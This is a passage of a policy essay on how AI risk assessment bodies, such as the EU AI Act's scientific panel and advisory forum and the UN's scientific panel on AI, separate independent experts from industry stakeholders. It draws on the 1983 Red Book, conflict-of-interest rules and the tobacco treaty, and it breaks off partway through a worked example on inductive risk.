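# Separating Stakeholder Advice from Scientific Judgment in AI Risk Assessment

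## Why risk assessors need industry and keep it at a distance

AI risk assessment means judging how likely AI systems are to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Companies assess their own products before release. Governments want a second judgment from people who do not sell the product, and since 2023 they have set up several expert bodies to provide one. A handful of AI companies hold much of the evidence that all these bodies need, but those companies are also stakeholders, meaning people or organisations with an interest in what the assessment concludes. Experts who exclude the companies may have to work from old or partial evidence, but involving them may lead readers to suspect, rightly or wrongly, that the companies shaped the conclusions.

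One proposed remedy divides the work between two groups. A scientific panel, whose members serve as individuals, writes or votes on the scientific conclusions. A separate forum of companies, civil society and other stakeholders gives advice but does not decide those conclusions. Whether this split works better than the alternatives depends on whether the experts can still learn from industry without being influenced by it, and whether governments and the public accept the result.

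### Judging whether a model could help make a weapon

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Assessors want to know whether it would help a person with little training make a biological weapon.

The easiest evidence to get is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Such a score shows that the model has knowledge, but not that a novice would get further with it than with a search engine. An attacker also needs equipment, regulated materials and some laboratory skill.

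Researchers therefore run uplift studies, in which they give one group the model and another only the internet, set both the same task, and compare the results. Because running or publishing a study of the real task could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, researchers substitute a harmless procedure that requires similar skills, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Early studies found no effect or a small one that was generally not statistically significant, but they had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers. Anthropic, a leading developer, later tested models without the relevant safeguards and found that they gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon.

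An assessor has to combine a high benchmark score, a few experiments with conflicting results, a guess about how closely the harmless task resembles the dangerous one, and a view of how hard the materials are to get. Competent people will weigh these differently, so a stake in the outcome can bias the result without anyone falsifying anything.

### What the developer knows and what it stands to gain

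Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, while outsiders often know none of this. Bengio and colleagues treat this gap as one of the main obstacles to governing AI, and each kind of information matters for assessing weapons risk. For example, filtering material on biological threats out of the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, so an assessor who doesn't know what the data contained lacks an important clue. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public, so an outsider who tests the best public model is not testing the most capable one. Outsiders cannot build their own copy to study either, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

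Companies gather more evidence after release by monitoring how people use their models, and they block accounts that they link to known malicious actors. Some have reported that attackers, including groups with ties to states, used their models in cyber operations. Outsiders learn about such misuse mostly from incident reports and threat intelligence of this kind, much of which draws on usage records that the companies hold.

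AI companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information about their systems secret. Secrecy protects intellectual property and security, and publishing detailed results from tests of a model's weapons-related abilities may be dangerous. But secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material, and outsiders can't tell which of these a company is doing.

Companies also have a financial interest in a finding of low risk, because it lets them sell sooner and with fewer safeguards. A developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who never bought the product. Companies sometimes act against this interest. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each released models with extra protections against biological misuse, although neither had definitive evidence that its models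 were dangerous. Anthropic reasoned that it could not rule the danger out. But the companies made these decisions under thresholds they had written themselves, and evaluators publish their results on biological and chemical risks in varying detail or not at all.

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal interest that could bias an expert's judgment, whether or not it does. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company has one, and an academic who has built a career on arguing that AI is dangerous, or that it is harmless, may have one too. Expert bodies have two standard tools for managing conflicts. A declaration of interests is an expert's written statement of such interests, which may be public or confidential. Recusal is an expert's withdrawal from a discussion or vote.

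Capture is a larger failure than an individual conflict of interest. It occurs when a public body regularly serves the industry it is meant to judge, and it can occur even if no member has a conflict. For example, a panel that gets nearly all its facts from one company's briefings may end up serving that company.

### Dividing the questions and dividing the people

Thinking about independence in this field usually starts with a book about chemicals, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), generally known as the Red Book. In the 1970s American regulators fought bitter public battles over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and critics blamed the way agencies assessed the risks. Congress ordered a study, which the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, published as the Red Book.

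Its committee drew a line between two activities. Risk assessment means using the available facts to judge how likely and how severe a harm is. Risk management means deciding what to do about a risk, including which risks to accept, and here economic, social and political concerns properly come in. The committee broke assessment into four steps, which carry over to the weapons example with some strain:

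1. Hazard identification: does the substance cause the harm at all? For a model, does it give any real help towards a weapon?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the chance of harm rise with exposure? For a model, how much does a given amount of help raise the chance of an attack? Nobody has good data on this.
3. Exposure assessment: how many people come into contact with the substance, and how much of it? For a model, who can use it, and behind what safeguards?
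4. Risk characterization: how large is the risk overall, and how uncertain is the estimate?

Whether the company should then release the model, restrict it or shelve it is a question of risk management.

The line between scientific assessment and policy was meant to protect trust. The National Academies committee argued that if economic or political considerations even appear to affect an assessment, the assessment can lose credibility and the decision based on it can lose legitimacy. The committee acknowledged that the line is not always clear, because assessors must make choices where data are missing, such as which mathematical model to use to infer the effects of low doses from those of high doses, and these choices may involve policy as well as science.

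The committee also did not want to move the assessors into a separate organisation. An industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, had proposed a science panel outside the regulatory agencies, and a bill in Congress made a similar proposal. The committee reviewed how the agencies were organised and found no clear evidence that formal separation kept management concerns out of the science. It expected a separate body to be slower and to communicate less with the people who needed its work. It instead asked for written assessments and review by independent scientists.

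Separating the questions leaves open who may answer them. The National Academies committee wanted review panel members chosen for competence. Employees of private businesses, environmental groups and government agencies could serve, but they had to sit out any review of a substance in which they or their employers had a substantial interest or on which they had taken a public position. The committee's own members included one from American Cyanamid, a chemical company, and one from the United Auto Workers, a trade union.

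A scientific panel with a separate advisory forum separates independent experts from stakeholders. It keeps a company's virologist out of the drafting even when the question is purely scientific. It does not by itself separate scientific questions from questions about how much risk society should bear, since professors with no stake in any company can still bring their views on acceptable risk into the assessment. People often confuse these two separations, but evidence about one does not settle the other. For example, the 1983 finding on formal separation came from comparing how agencies arranged their own staff, so it has little bearing on whether company scientists should vote.

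### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The Red Book committee used the terms credibility and legitimacy without defining them much. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) defined both exactly in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* and added a third test, salience. They had studied how scientific information reaches decision-makers in American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries.

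Credibility is how far an audience believes the conclusions are scientifically sound. Salience is how relevant the conclusions are to the decisions people have to make, including whether they arrive in time. Legitimacy is how far those affected accept the body and its procedure as fair. All three are judgments by particular audiences, so ministers in one country can accept a report that farmers in another reject. Most audiences cannot check the science themselves, so they judge credibility by who took part and how, and they tend to discount findings if they think that interests decided the result.

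Cash and colleagues argue that advice has to meet a minimum standard of salience, credibility and legitimacy at the same time. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on salience because the governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, a 2003 journal article by the same group, concludes that institutions do better when they raise all three together.

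Salience, credibility and legitimacy are hard to achieve together, because a step that raises one often lowers another. Suppose the weapons assessors ask the developer's own biosecurity team to help choose the questions. Salience increases because the team knows what the next model can do, but credibility may fall because the company has helped choose the questions used to assess its own model. Excluding the team has the opposite effects. Inviting every affected group can increase legitimacy by making the procedure fairer, but it can also blur the question or make the science look like a negotiation. With AI, even credibility alone involves a trade-off, because an assessment needs the developer's data to be technically sound and distance from the developer to be trusted.

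One way around the problem is to separate the steps in time. In the US National Assessment of climate change, regional stakeholder groups first helped to set the agenda, and a narrower group of experts then did the analysis. An advisory forum beside a scientific panel uses much the same idea. The cases behind the three tests differ from AI, though, because water managers and fishery scientists were mostly not assessing a company's product with data that only the company had. The tests help describe the problem, but they do not predict which arrangement will succeed.

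### Four places for industry

An assessment body can give industry's experts one of four places:

1. Full membership. They draft and vote like everyone else, subject to whatever rules the body has on declarations and recusal.
2. A seat without a vote. An observer may attend and sometimes speak at the panel's meetings but may not draft or vote. A specialist whom the panel calls in to answer technical questions is in much the same position.
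3. A separate advisory forum, where they give advice alongside other stakeholders and the panel reaches its conclusions without them.
4. No formal role. The panel works from published research and from whatever companies release or the law obliges them to hand over.

Full membership lets industry contribute its knowledge directly to the text, but also gives it the most direct influence over what the text says. Giving industry no formal role limits both in principle, but a company without a seat can still publish studies, fund academics or telephone a panel member without anyone taking minutes.

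Most of the recent evidence comes from three AI bodies, which have made different choices. The European Union separates scientific experts from stakeholders most clearly. In June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who focus on general-purpose AI models, and a separate advisory forum with members from academia, civil society and industry. Both advise the authorities that enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. EU law calls the companies under scrutiny "providers", meaning companies or other bodies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market.

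The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report. They present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments that companies and civil society also attend, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Dialogue's main purpose is to discuss AI governance in light of the panel's findings, although it looks like an advisory forum. The panel released its first findings on 1 July, days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Some panel members also work in industry. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four whose main jobs are at large US technology companies.

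The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Independent experts write it, and companies comment on a draft but have no say over the final text. Their role is closest to that of a non-voting member. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two bodies don't provide entirely independent evidence about how to handle industry.

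## The case for a separate advisory forum

Supporters of a separate advisory forum base their case on the fact that a company can tell experts what it knows without helping to decide what they conclude.

Declarations and recusal can keep company interests out of a panel's conclusions when the panel reviews many substances and each member has a stake in only a few. The Red Book committee relied on recusal when it let industry scientists serve on review panels. General-purpose AI has only a handful of leading developers, which compete for the same customers, so an engineer at one of them has a stake in almost every question. Her employer would benefit from a finding that a rival's model could help make a weapon, and would be hurt by a finding that all such models could. Recusal would keep her out of most meetings. In an advisory forum she can speak about everything, because everyone knows she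 isn't there as a neutral judge.

A forum can also keep a record of who argued for what. Readers of a report cannot tell when a company scientist on the panel has persuaded colleagues to soften a sentence. If a forum member makes the same argument in writing and the panel publishes it, readers can compare the comment with the final text. A forum has room, too, for small firms and civil society groups that would never win a seat on a panel of twenty.

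### The Oxford proposal for the UN

The first draft of the UN resolution on an AI panel, dated 19 March 2025, would have required experts to disclose their interests, but it gave industry and civil society no precise role. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested such a role in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written for the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University's Oxford Martin School.

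An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write the panel's annual report. People who work for a government or a private business, or earn significant consultancy fees from either, could not join. Morse and colleagues want this rule for scientific credibility. Former employees could serve, so the committee could recruit people who recently worked at a leading developer and know how it tests its models, though they may still own shares in the company or hope to return.

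An industry council would have seats for large and small developers, firms that build applications for particular uses, and businesses that deploy AI. It would meet at least three times a year, starting early in the drafting, and comment on the working draft. Morse and colleagues reason that people in industry have unparalleled information about what AI systems can do, and that they may share more of it if the meetings are regular. That is plausible, since a company that expects to face the same experts again in four months has a reason not to mislead them. But the precedents they cite, such as the dialogues that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change holds with businesses and indigenous peoples, show only that such meetings are common, not that companies disclose more at them. The mix of seats may matter as much as the schedule, because a hospital that uses a model has reasons to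 report the model's failures that the developer lacks.

A second council would give civil society groups the same access. Morse and colleagues value these groups for drawing attention to AI's effects on marginalised people.

Either council could add a footnote to the annual report if all its members agreed. The proposal does not explain why the vote must be unanimous, but the rule would prevent a single developer from attaching a protest to every finding it disliked, because it would need the consent of its rivals and customers. An objection that did get through would deserve attention. It might point to a factual mistake that everyone in the industry can see, or to a finding that threatens all their profits, and readers would see both the objection and the experts' text.

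Four working groups would do the preparatory work for the annual report, covering capabilities and risks, social and economic impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each would have 15 to 20 experts. Morse and colleagues relax the separation here by allowing up to three members of each group to have ties to industry or civil society, because the panel needs the most up-to-date information. These members, up to twelve across the four groups, would take part in drafting.

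Three experts with ties could not outvote the rest of a working group of 15 or 20, but the groups would decide by consensus, so a single member could hold up a text. Morse and colleagues would have the groups report all credible positions. This makes deadlock less likely, but it also gives a company's expert grounds to have the company's view included if the expert can present it as credible. The expert committee would then approve the group's report by a two-thirds majority and write the annual report itself. The experts with ties would therefore help prepare the material behind the final conclusions but would not decide the conclusions themselves. The exception for these experts suggests that Morse and colleagues did not expect the councils alone to bring in enough current knowledge.

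Governments would have more power than companies. A council of 40 states would approve the choice of experts and the final report. Any one state could add a dissenting footnote, and a two-thirds majority (27 states) could change the wording. Morse and colleagues accept this political influence because they think governments will use a report more if they have endorsed it. However, a company that cannot persuade the experts could still lobby the states. The UN did not adopt the rule against current ties to industry, and some members of its panel work for technology companies.

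### Panel and forum in EU law

The European Union created its advisory forum in Article 67 of the AI Act and its scientific panel in *Article 68 Scientific panel of independent experts* (2024). The Commission set out detailed rules for the panel in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Three other bodies are also involved. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's in-house science service. The AI Board consists of one representative from each member state.

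The European Commission chose 174 forum members from more than 700 applicants. The forum also has five permanent members (FRA, 2026): the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), the EU's cybersecurity agency and three European standards bodies.

| | Scientific panel | Advisory forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 individuals serving in a personal capacity | 174 appointed members and five permanent ones |
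| Selection | The Commission chooses them for expertise, with one to three from each EU and European Economic Area country if suitable people apply | The Commission chooses stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests |
| Independence | No job with a provider during the two-year term, and no contract with one that could affect independence | No rule against ties to providers |
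| Declarations of interests | Compulsory and public, including relevant interests of close family | Article 67 requires none |
| Votes | A third of members can authorise a request for company information; a majority can issue an alert about a model | Article 67 sets no voting rule; the forum writes its own rules of procedure |
| Hearings | The chair may ask for a hearing with stakeholders if three members want one; the public can see who took part and what they concluded | The forum may invite outside experts and stakeholders to its meetings |
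| Secretariat | The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre | Article 67 names none |

Panel members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, while the forum gives opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them. The forum's balance is also open to dispute. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group with a seat on the forum, counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, about a fifth of the forum's 174 members.

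The independence rule excludes anyone who currently works for a provider of AI systems, whether that is OpenAI or a small firm that sells recruitment software. It excludes people with contracts only if those contracts could affect their independence. This limit makes sense, because a ban on all contracts would exclude any professor who pays for a chatbot, but it leaves officials to judge which contracts matter. Past jobs do not disqualify an applicant, and the rule does not clearly cover employees of a testing company whose clients are AI developers, since the company, rather than the employee, holds the contracts.

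Declarations are meant to catch what this rule misses. The form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) covers jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts in the past five years with any organisation that has an interest in the panel's field. Applicants also list patents, expert testimony and research funding that they or their institutions received from such organisations. They must declare any investment of more than €10,000 in one company, or a smaller one that carries at least 5% of the voting rights. The Commission publishes the forms of the people it appoints, but asks search engines not to list them.

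A declared interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Commission staff decide whether it amounts to a conflict, and if it does, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as barring them from drafting certain opinions or from taking part in certain discussions and votes. So the EU uses recusal inside the panel as well as separating the panel from the forum.

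The European Commission reports that most of the EU panel's 60 experts work in academia and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Yoshua Bengio is one of them, so the panel shares a member with the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report*.

### How the panel obtains confidential information

Suppose panel members suspect that a new model would give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer has run its own uplift studies but published only a short summary. The implementing regulation and *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, set out how the experts could get the full studies:

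1. The Commission consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors.
2. The rapporteur writes a request, which at least a third of the panel (20 members) must authorise. It has to show that the work cannot be done without the studies and that the rapporteur is asking for no more than the work requires.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It can ask for more detail, in which case the request does not count as complete until the detail arrives. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.
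4. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to send the developer a formal request. It may hold what the law calls a structured dialogue with the developer first.
5. The developer must supply the studies within the period the Commission sets. It risks a fine if what it supplies is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.
6. The rapporteur promises to use the studies only for the stated purpose and explains how the team will keep them confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.
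7. The rapporteur and the two contributors read the studies through a secure system for a limited time.

For supporters of the split, this procedure has a large advantage over inviting the developer's scientists onto the panel, where they could choose what to mention. A company that receives a formal request has to answer the question put to it, and a false answer may cost it money.

The AI Office controls the route at several points, though, and neither it nor the Commission has to act on a request. The experts also need to know what to ask for. They can name a study that the developer has mentioned in public, but they may never learn of a worrying result known only inside the company. Members who begin work on an alert by themselves still need an appointed rapporteur before they can request company documents.

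Even when the request for access succeeds, 57 of the panel's 60 members do not see the studies. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel may alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. A majority of the panel, 31 members, must agree to the alert, and at least 28 of them would not have read the developer's studies themselves. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert or close it.

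*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, provides a second route that depends less on the developer's documents. The AI Office can test a model itself if those documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint panel members to run the tests and may demand access to the model, including its source code. An expert with that access could run a new uplift study instead of reading the developer's. This is probably EU law's best answer to the worry that independent experts will know too little. But the AI Office, not the panel, decides whether to test, and it must consult the Board first.

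### No formal channel from forum to panel

EU law creates no formal link between the forum and the panel, although forum members employed by AI companies could help the panel work out what to ask, since they would know what studies their companies run. Under Article 67 the forum advises the Board and the Commission, and the implementing regulation on the panel never mentions the forum. The forum does have a formal link to the Board, because its representatives may attend some of the Board's sub-groups as observers under *Article 65*, in the European Commission's text. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left Articles 67 and 68 unchanged.

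Information can still pass informally between the forum and the panel. The AI Office, which helps to run the panel's secretariat, could pass on what the Commission hears from the forum. The panel could call forum members to a hearing, and the forum could invite panel members to a meeting. While the Commission was drafting the regulation, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed in *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that the panel be required to consult industry, academia and civil society before issuing an opinion or an alert. The final text permits hearings but does not require them.

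The gap can be defended using the Red Book's distinction between assessing a risk and managing it. Much of the forum's work concerns management. For example, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the Commission must consult the forum when asking standards bodies to write technical standards for the Act. What a standard should require depends partly on costs and values, which companies and civil society groups have every right to argue about. On this reading, the EU lets stakeholders advise the people who manage risks but keeps them apart from the people who assess risks.

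If so, the EU forum serves a different purpose from the Oxford councils. Morse and colleagues wanted their industry council to bring companies' knowledge to the people drafting the report. The EU relies on its legal powers to obtain that knowledge and uses its forum mainly to hear stakeholders' views on how to apply the law. The Oxford councils could therefore fail if companies hold back at meetings, while the EU panel could fail if officials are slow to use their powers or experts do not know what to request.

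### Eliminating conflicts instead of managing them

Some critics think the EU panel is still too open to industry. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) made this argument to the Commission in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). Article 68 requires the AI Office to "actively manage" potential conflicts of interest. ICCL considered that impossible because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." It also warned that companies could get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not impartial.

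ICCL did not expect the Commission to have trouble finding 60 experts without conflicts of interest, since European governments fund many of the best academics. ICCL suggested that if the Commission did run short, it should consider experts with conflicts for the forum and keep them off the panel. The forum could then include professors with industry grants as well as company employees.

The letter is not entirely consistent about how many independent experts exist. To show how far industry money has spread, ICCL quoted a senior American competition official who said that truly neutral academic experts were increasingly rare. If he was right about AI, a strict rule on conflicts of interest would leave few eligible experts. How few depends largely on what counts as a conflict. The Commission's form asks about support for an applicant's institution as well as for the applicant, so a computer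 scientist may have to answer yes because a colleague has a grant from Google. A rule that excluded everyone in that position might remove a large part of the field, including people who have never taken company money.

The Commission's draft regulation barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider, according to ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), and listed the absence of conflicts of interest among the selection criteria. ICCL wanted the Commission to go further and make anyone with a declared conflict ineligible. The final regulation instead loosened these rules. Its explicit ban covers only jobs and contracts, so an expert with shares in an AI company must declare them if they exceed the threshold but does not automatically lose the seat. It also drops the criterion on the absence of conflicts, although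 experts must still be independent and impartial.

ICCL also wanted the panel to have better access to company information. It proposed deadlines for the AI Office, publication of the Office's decisions on requests, and removal of the references to trade secrets, since panel members already have a legal duty of secrecy. The final text includes the two-week deadlines, but it keeps the references to trade secrets and requires the AI Office to report its decisions to the Board, not to the public. Better access fits well with ICCL's demand for stricter independence, because a panel with fewer members who know AI companies from the inside depends more on what it can compel companies to reveal.

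### The tobacco rule

Tobacco control goes further still. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty obliges the parties to protect their public health policies on tobacco from the industry's commercial and other vested interests. The treaty had 183 parties in March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). In November 2008 the parties adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which explain how to meet this obligation.

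The guidelines start from the principle that the interests of the tobacco industry and of public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Under the guidelines, governments should deal with the industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it, and in public where possible. They should not let anyone employed by the industry join a government body, committee or advisory group that sets or carries out policy on tobacco or public health. That would rule out a forum like the EU's, where companies advise on how to apply the law that governs them. The article is binding, but the guidelines are recommendations, which countries follow as far as their own law allows.

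Governments still require tobacco companies to provide information under this regime. The guidelines recommend that companies report regularly on production, market share, marketing, revenue, lobbying and political donations, with penalties for false or misleading information. This supports ICCL's view that a government can exclude an industry and still require it to disclose what it knows.

The comparison with tobacco is weakened by differences between the two industries. Cigarettes cause disease and death when used as intended, and the World Health Assembly concluded from the tobacco industry's own documents that it had worked for years to subvert public health policy. Most uses of AI do not harm anyone, and a developer also loses if its model helps to cause a catastrophe. Governments can specify in advance the sales and marketing figures they want from tobacco companies, and scientists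 can buy cigarettes and study smokers without the companies' help, but an AI assessor may need to know about an unexpected result from last month in a model that the developer has not released. The tobacco rule is therefore better evidence that governments can exclude an industry from policy than that AI assessors could do without the AI industry's advice.

### What supporters of a forum have to show

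Supporters of a separate forum need to show that financial and professional ties bias experts' judgment. If an engineer at an AI company and an independent academic would draw the same conclusion from the same uplift study, moving the engineer to the forum deprives the panel of some expertise without making its conclusions more accurate.

They also have to show that most of what the engineer knows still reaches the panel. A formal request can produce a study, but it is less likely to produce the remark that the study used an old version of the model or that the testers gave up too early. The Oxford proposal addresses this with regular meetings and a few seats in the working groups, and the EU does so with testing powers and optional hearings. These methods can be imperfect, but the loss of knowledge has to do less damage than the bias that the split removes.

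The split also has to keep company influence out after the company scientists have left the panel. Companies can still fund the panel's academics, lobby the governments that approve its report, or talk to the officials who decide what it may see. If they do, the split could make matters worse, because this influence is harder to see than a company employee on the panel.

Lastly, governments and the public have to trust the result more than they would trust a mixed panel's. That added trust could justify a forum even if ties turned out not to bias anyone, as long as people believe they do. But most people will never read the rules on who may vote, and a government that dislikes a finding can always say the experts did not understand the technology.

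## Two cases against the split

Some critics would give company scientists a vote on the panel because they think a panel without them knows too little. Others object that the split rests on a mistaken idea of science, since nobody can judge a risk without also deciding how bad each kind of mistake would be. The two groups make conflicting assumptions, because the first trusts company scientists to set aside their employers' interests and the second doubts that any expert is free of values.

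### Seats for company scientists

In early 2025, while the UN was designing its AI panel, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, argued that the panel must include company representatives alongside people from universities and government laboratories. Its reason was that so much of the expertise is in the private sector. CCIA proposed a steering committee with one or two members each from governments, industry, academia, civil society and the technical community. These members would nominate experts from their own sectors and then choose the panel's chair. CCIA suggested adapting the structure of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. ICANN is an odd model for a scientific panel because much of its work is making rules, and interested parties have a stronger claim to help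 make rules than to help decide scientific findings.

CCIA (2025) repeated the request in April when it marked up the first draft of the UN resolution. It added the word "multistakeholder" before both committees in the draft and replaced scientific "assessments" of AI with scientific "understanding". It kept the clauses under which members would serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests. The International Chamber of Commerce, a global business organisation, took a similar position. ICC (2025) wanted private-sector scientists on the panel because many AI breakthroughs come from companies, and argued that disclosure and service in a personal capacity would ensure impartial work.

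Neither organisation explained how one person can represent industry and also serve in a personal capacity. A representative argues the case of the people who sent her, which a member serving in a personal capacity should ignore. The UN kept the rule on personal capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel "fully independent" when he submitted its 40 names in February 2026 (CGTN, 2026), although some members work for technology companies.

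Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who worked on the AI Act, takes a milder view in a personal capacity. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) argues that the best people in the field often have some contact with industry, such as a research grant, policy work or a contract for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). He thinks this need not matter if a decent number of panel members have no such ties and the panel is "impartial as a group". He particularly wanted outside evaluators who had found dangerous capabilities in models they did not build, and was not asking for seats for company employees.

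### Whether a panel can do without them

The case for giving industry scientists seats on a panel starts from the scarcity of expertise elsewhere. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, observe that the private sector plays an especially large part in AI science. Without its scientists, a panel could end up assessing outdated models.

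The EU's experience suggests that qualified outsiders are not so rare. Hundreds of people applied for the 60 seats on its panel, according to Zenner. The European Commission filled the seats under a rule that excludes current employees of AI providers, and it lists frontier AI, technical auditing and industry among the members' areas of experience. This doesn't show how the members compare with the people the rule excluded. National quotas also narrow the field. Zenner complained that member states had insisted on them, and he doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced AI.

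CCIA weakened its own argument by asking the panel to synthesise existing research rather than start new research. A panel that summarises published work has less need for people who know what companies haven't published. Company scientists also couldn't freely share unpublished information, because they owe their employers confidentiality and a rival's employee might be on the panel.

She could still offer know-how, such as how long a serious test takes or what a suspicious score looks like, which is best shared in conversation. Suppose a draft takes reassurance from an uplift study that found no effect. A panel member who has run such studies can object at once that the participants had only an afternoon with the model, before her colleagues rely on the result elsewhere in the draft. If she sat in an advisory forum instead, she might see the draft months later, or never. CCIA asked for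 "non-siloed participation". Supporters of stakeholder seats can also point to the industry engineers on the technical panels that advise governments on protecting the ozone layer.

Daily contact also gives her daily chances to soften the text, and colleagues who have come to like her may not notice. A panel can also talk to people without giving them a vote. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) describes an American review of sulfites, which stop food from discolouring but had caused severe allergic reactions and some deaths. An expert panel working for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first proposed warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and scientists who studied the reactions, the panel decided that labels would not protect sensitive people everywhere and recommended banning sulfites on some foods, such as fresh produce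 in salad bars. The FDA agreed and met no serious opposition.

The panel changed its advice after one open meeting, without extra seats. But sulfites were an easier subject than AI. Doctors had reported the reactions in medical journals, so the panel did not depend on the food industry to learn that the problem existed.

Membership might also make companies more willing to share information. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) wanted a body that would pool private-sector knowledge and protect corporate intellectual property, so that all the major companies would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. The seven authors included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They also wanted the body to be free of commercial bias. Pouget and colleagues doubt that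 these aims are so easily combined. They warn that conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition could bias the data that companies choose to share, and a seat on the panel removes none of those motives.

### Whether interests cancel out

Supporters of a mixed panel can accept that company scientists are biased and still want them as members, because they expect other members to be biased the other way. Suppose 20 members each estimate the probability that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the panel takes the average. If five members' estimates are 20 percentage points too low because of their company ties, the average will be 5 points too low. Five other members whose estimates are 20 points too high would cancel that error.

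In practice, nobody knows how large anyone's error is, so nobody can appoint members to offset it. Readers can learn from a declaration of interests which way a member might lean, but not how far. Rival companies don't reliably balance one another either, since they all gain from a finding that the whole class of models is safe.

Someone also has to decide when a group is balanced. EU law avoids this problem by testing each expert's independence separately, and ICCL argued that the EU panel should avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. Jasanoff is more sympathetic to balance. She reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) successfully picked members of its Science Advisory Board to cover a range of scientific and philosophical positions. But she adds that this approach gives the agency a lot of freedom in choosing experts and works only if its staff are experienced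 and honest.

Covering a range of scientific positions is different from giving each interest its own seat. Scientists vigorously rejected a proposal to designate seats on the EPA's board for industry, environmental groups and other political interests. Jasanoff thinks they had a point, because such a committee exists largely to certify that the science is sound, and political ties weaken its ability to do so. Her objection counts against CCIA's plan to have each sector nominate its own experts, but much less against Zenner's plan, under which an academic with a company grant would serve as an academic.

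### How much evidence is enough

The other line of criticism comes from philosophy. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments as part of their scientific work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

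Suppose a panel must call a model either dangerous or safe, where "dangerous" means that it would give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, given the panel's evidence. Wrongly calling it dangerous does 1 unit of harm, because its release is delayed and users go without it. Wrongly calling it safe does 20 units of harm.

- If the panel says "safe", it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is 20p.
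- If the panel says "dangerous", it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p.

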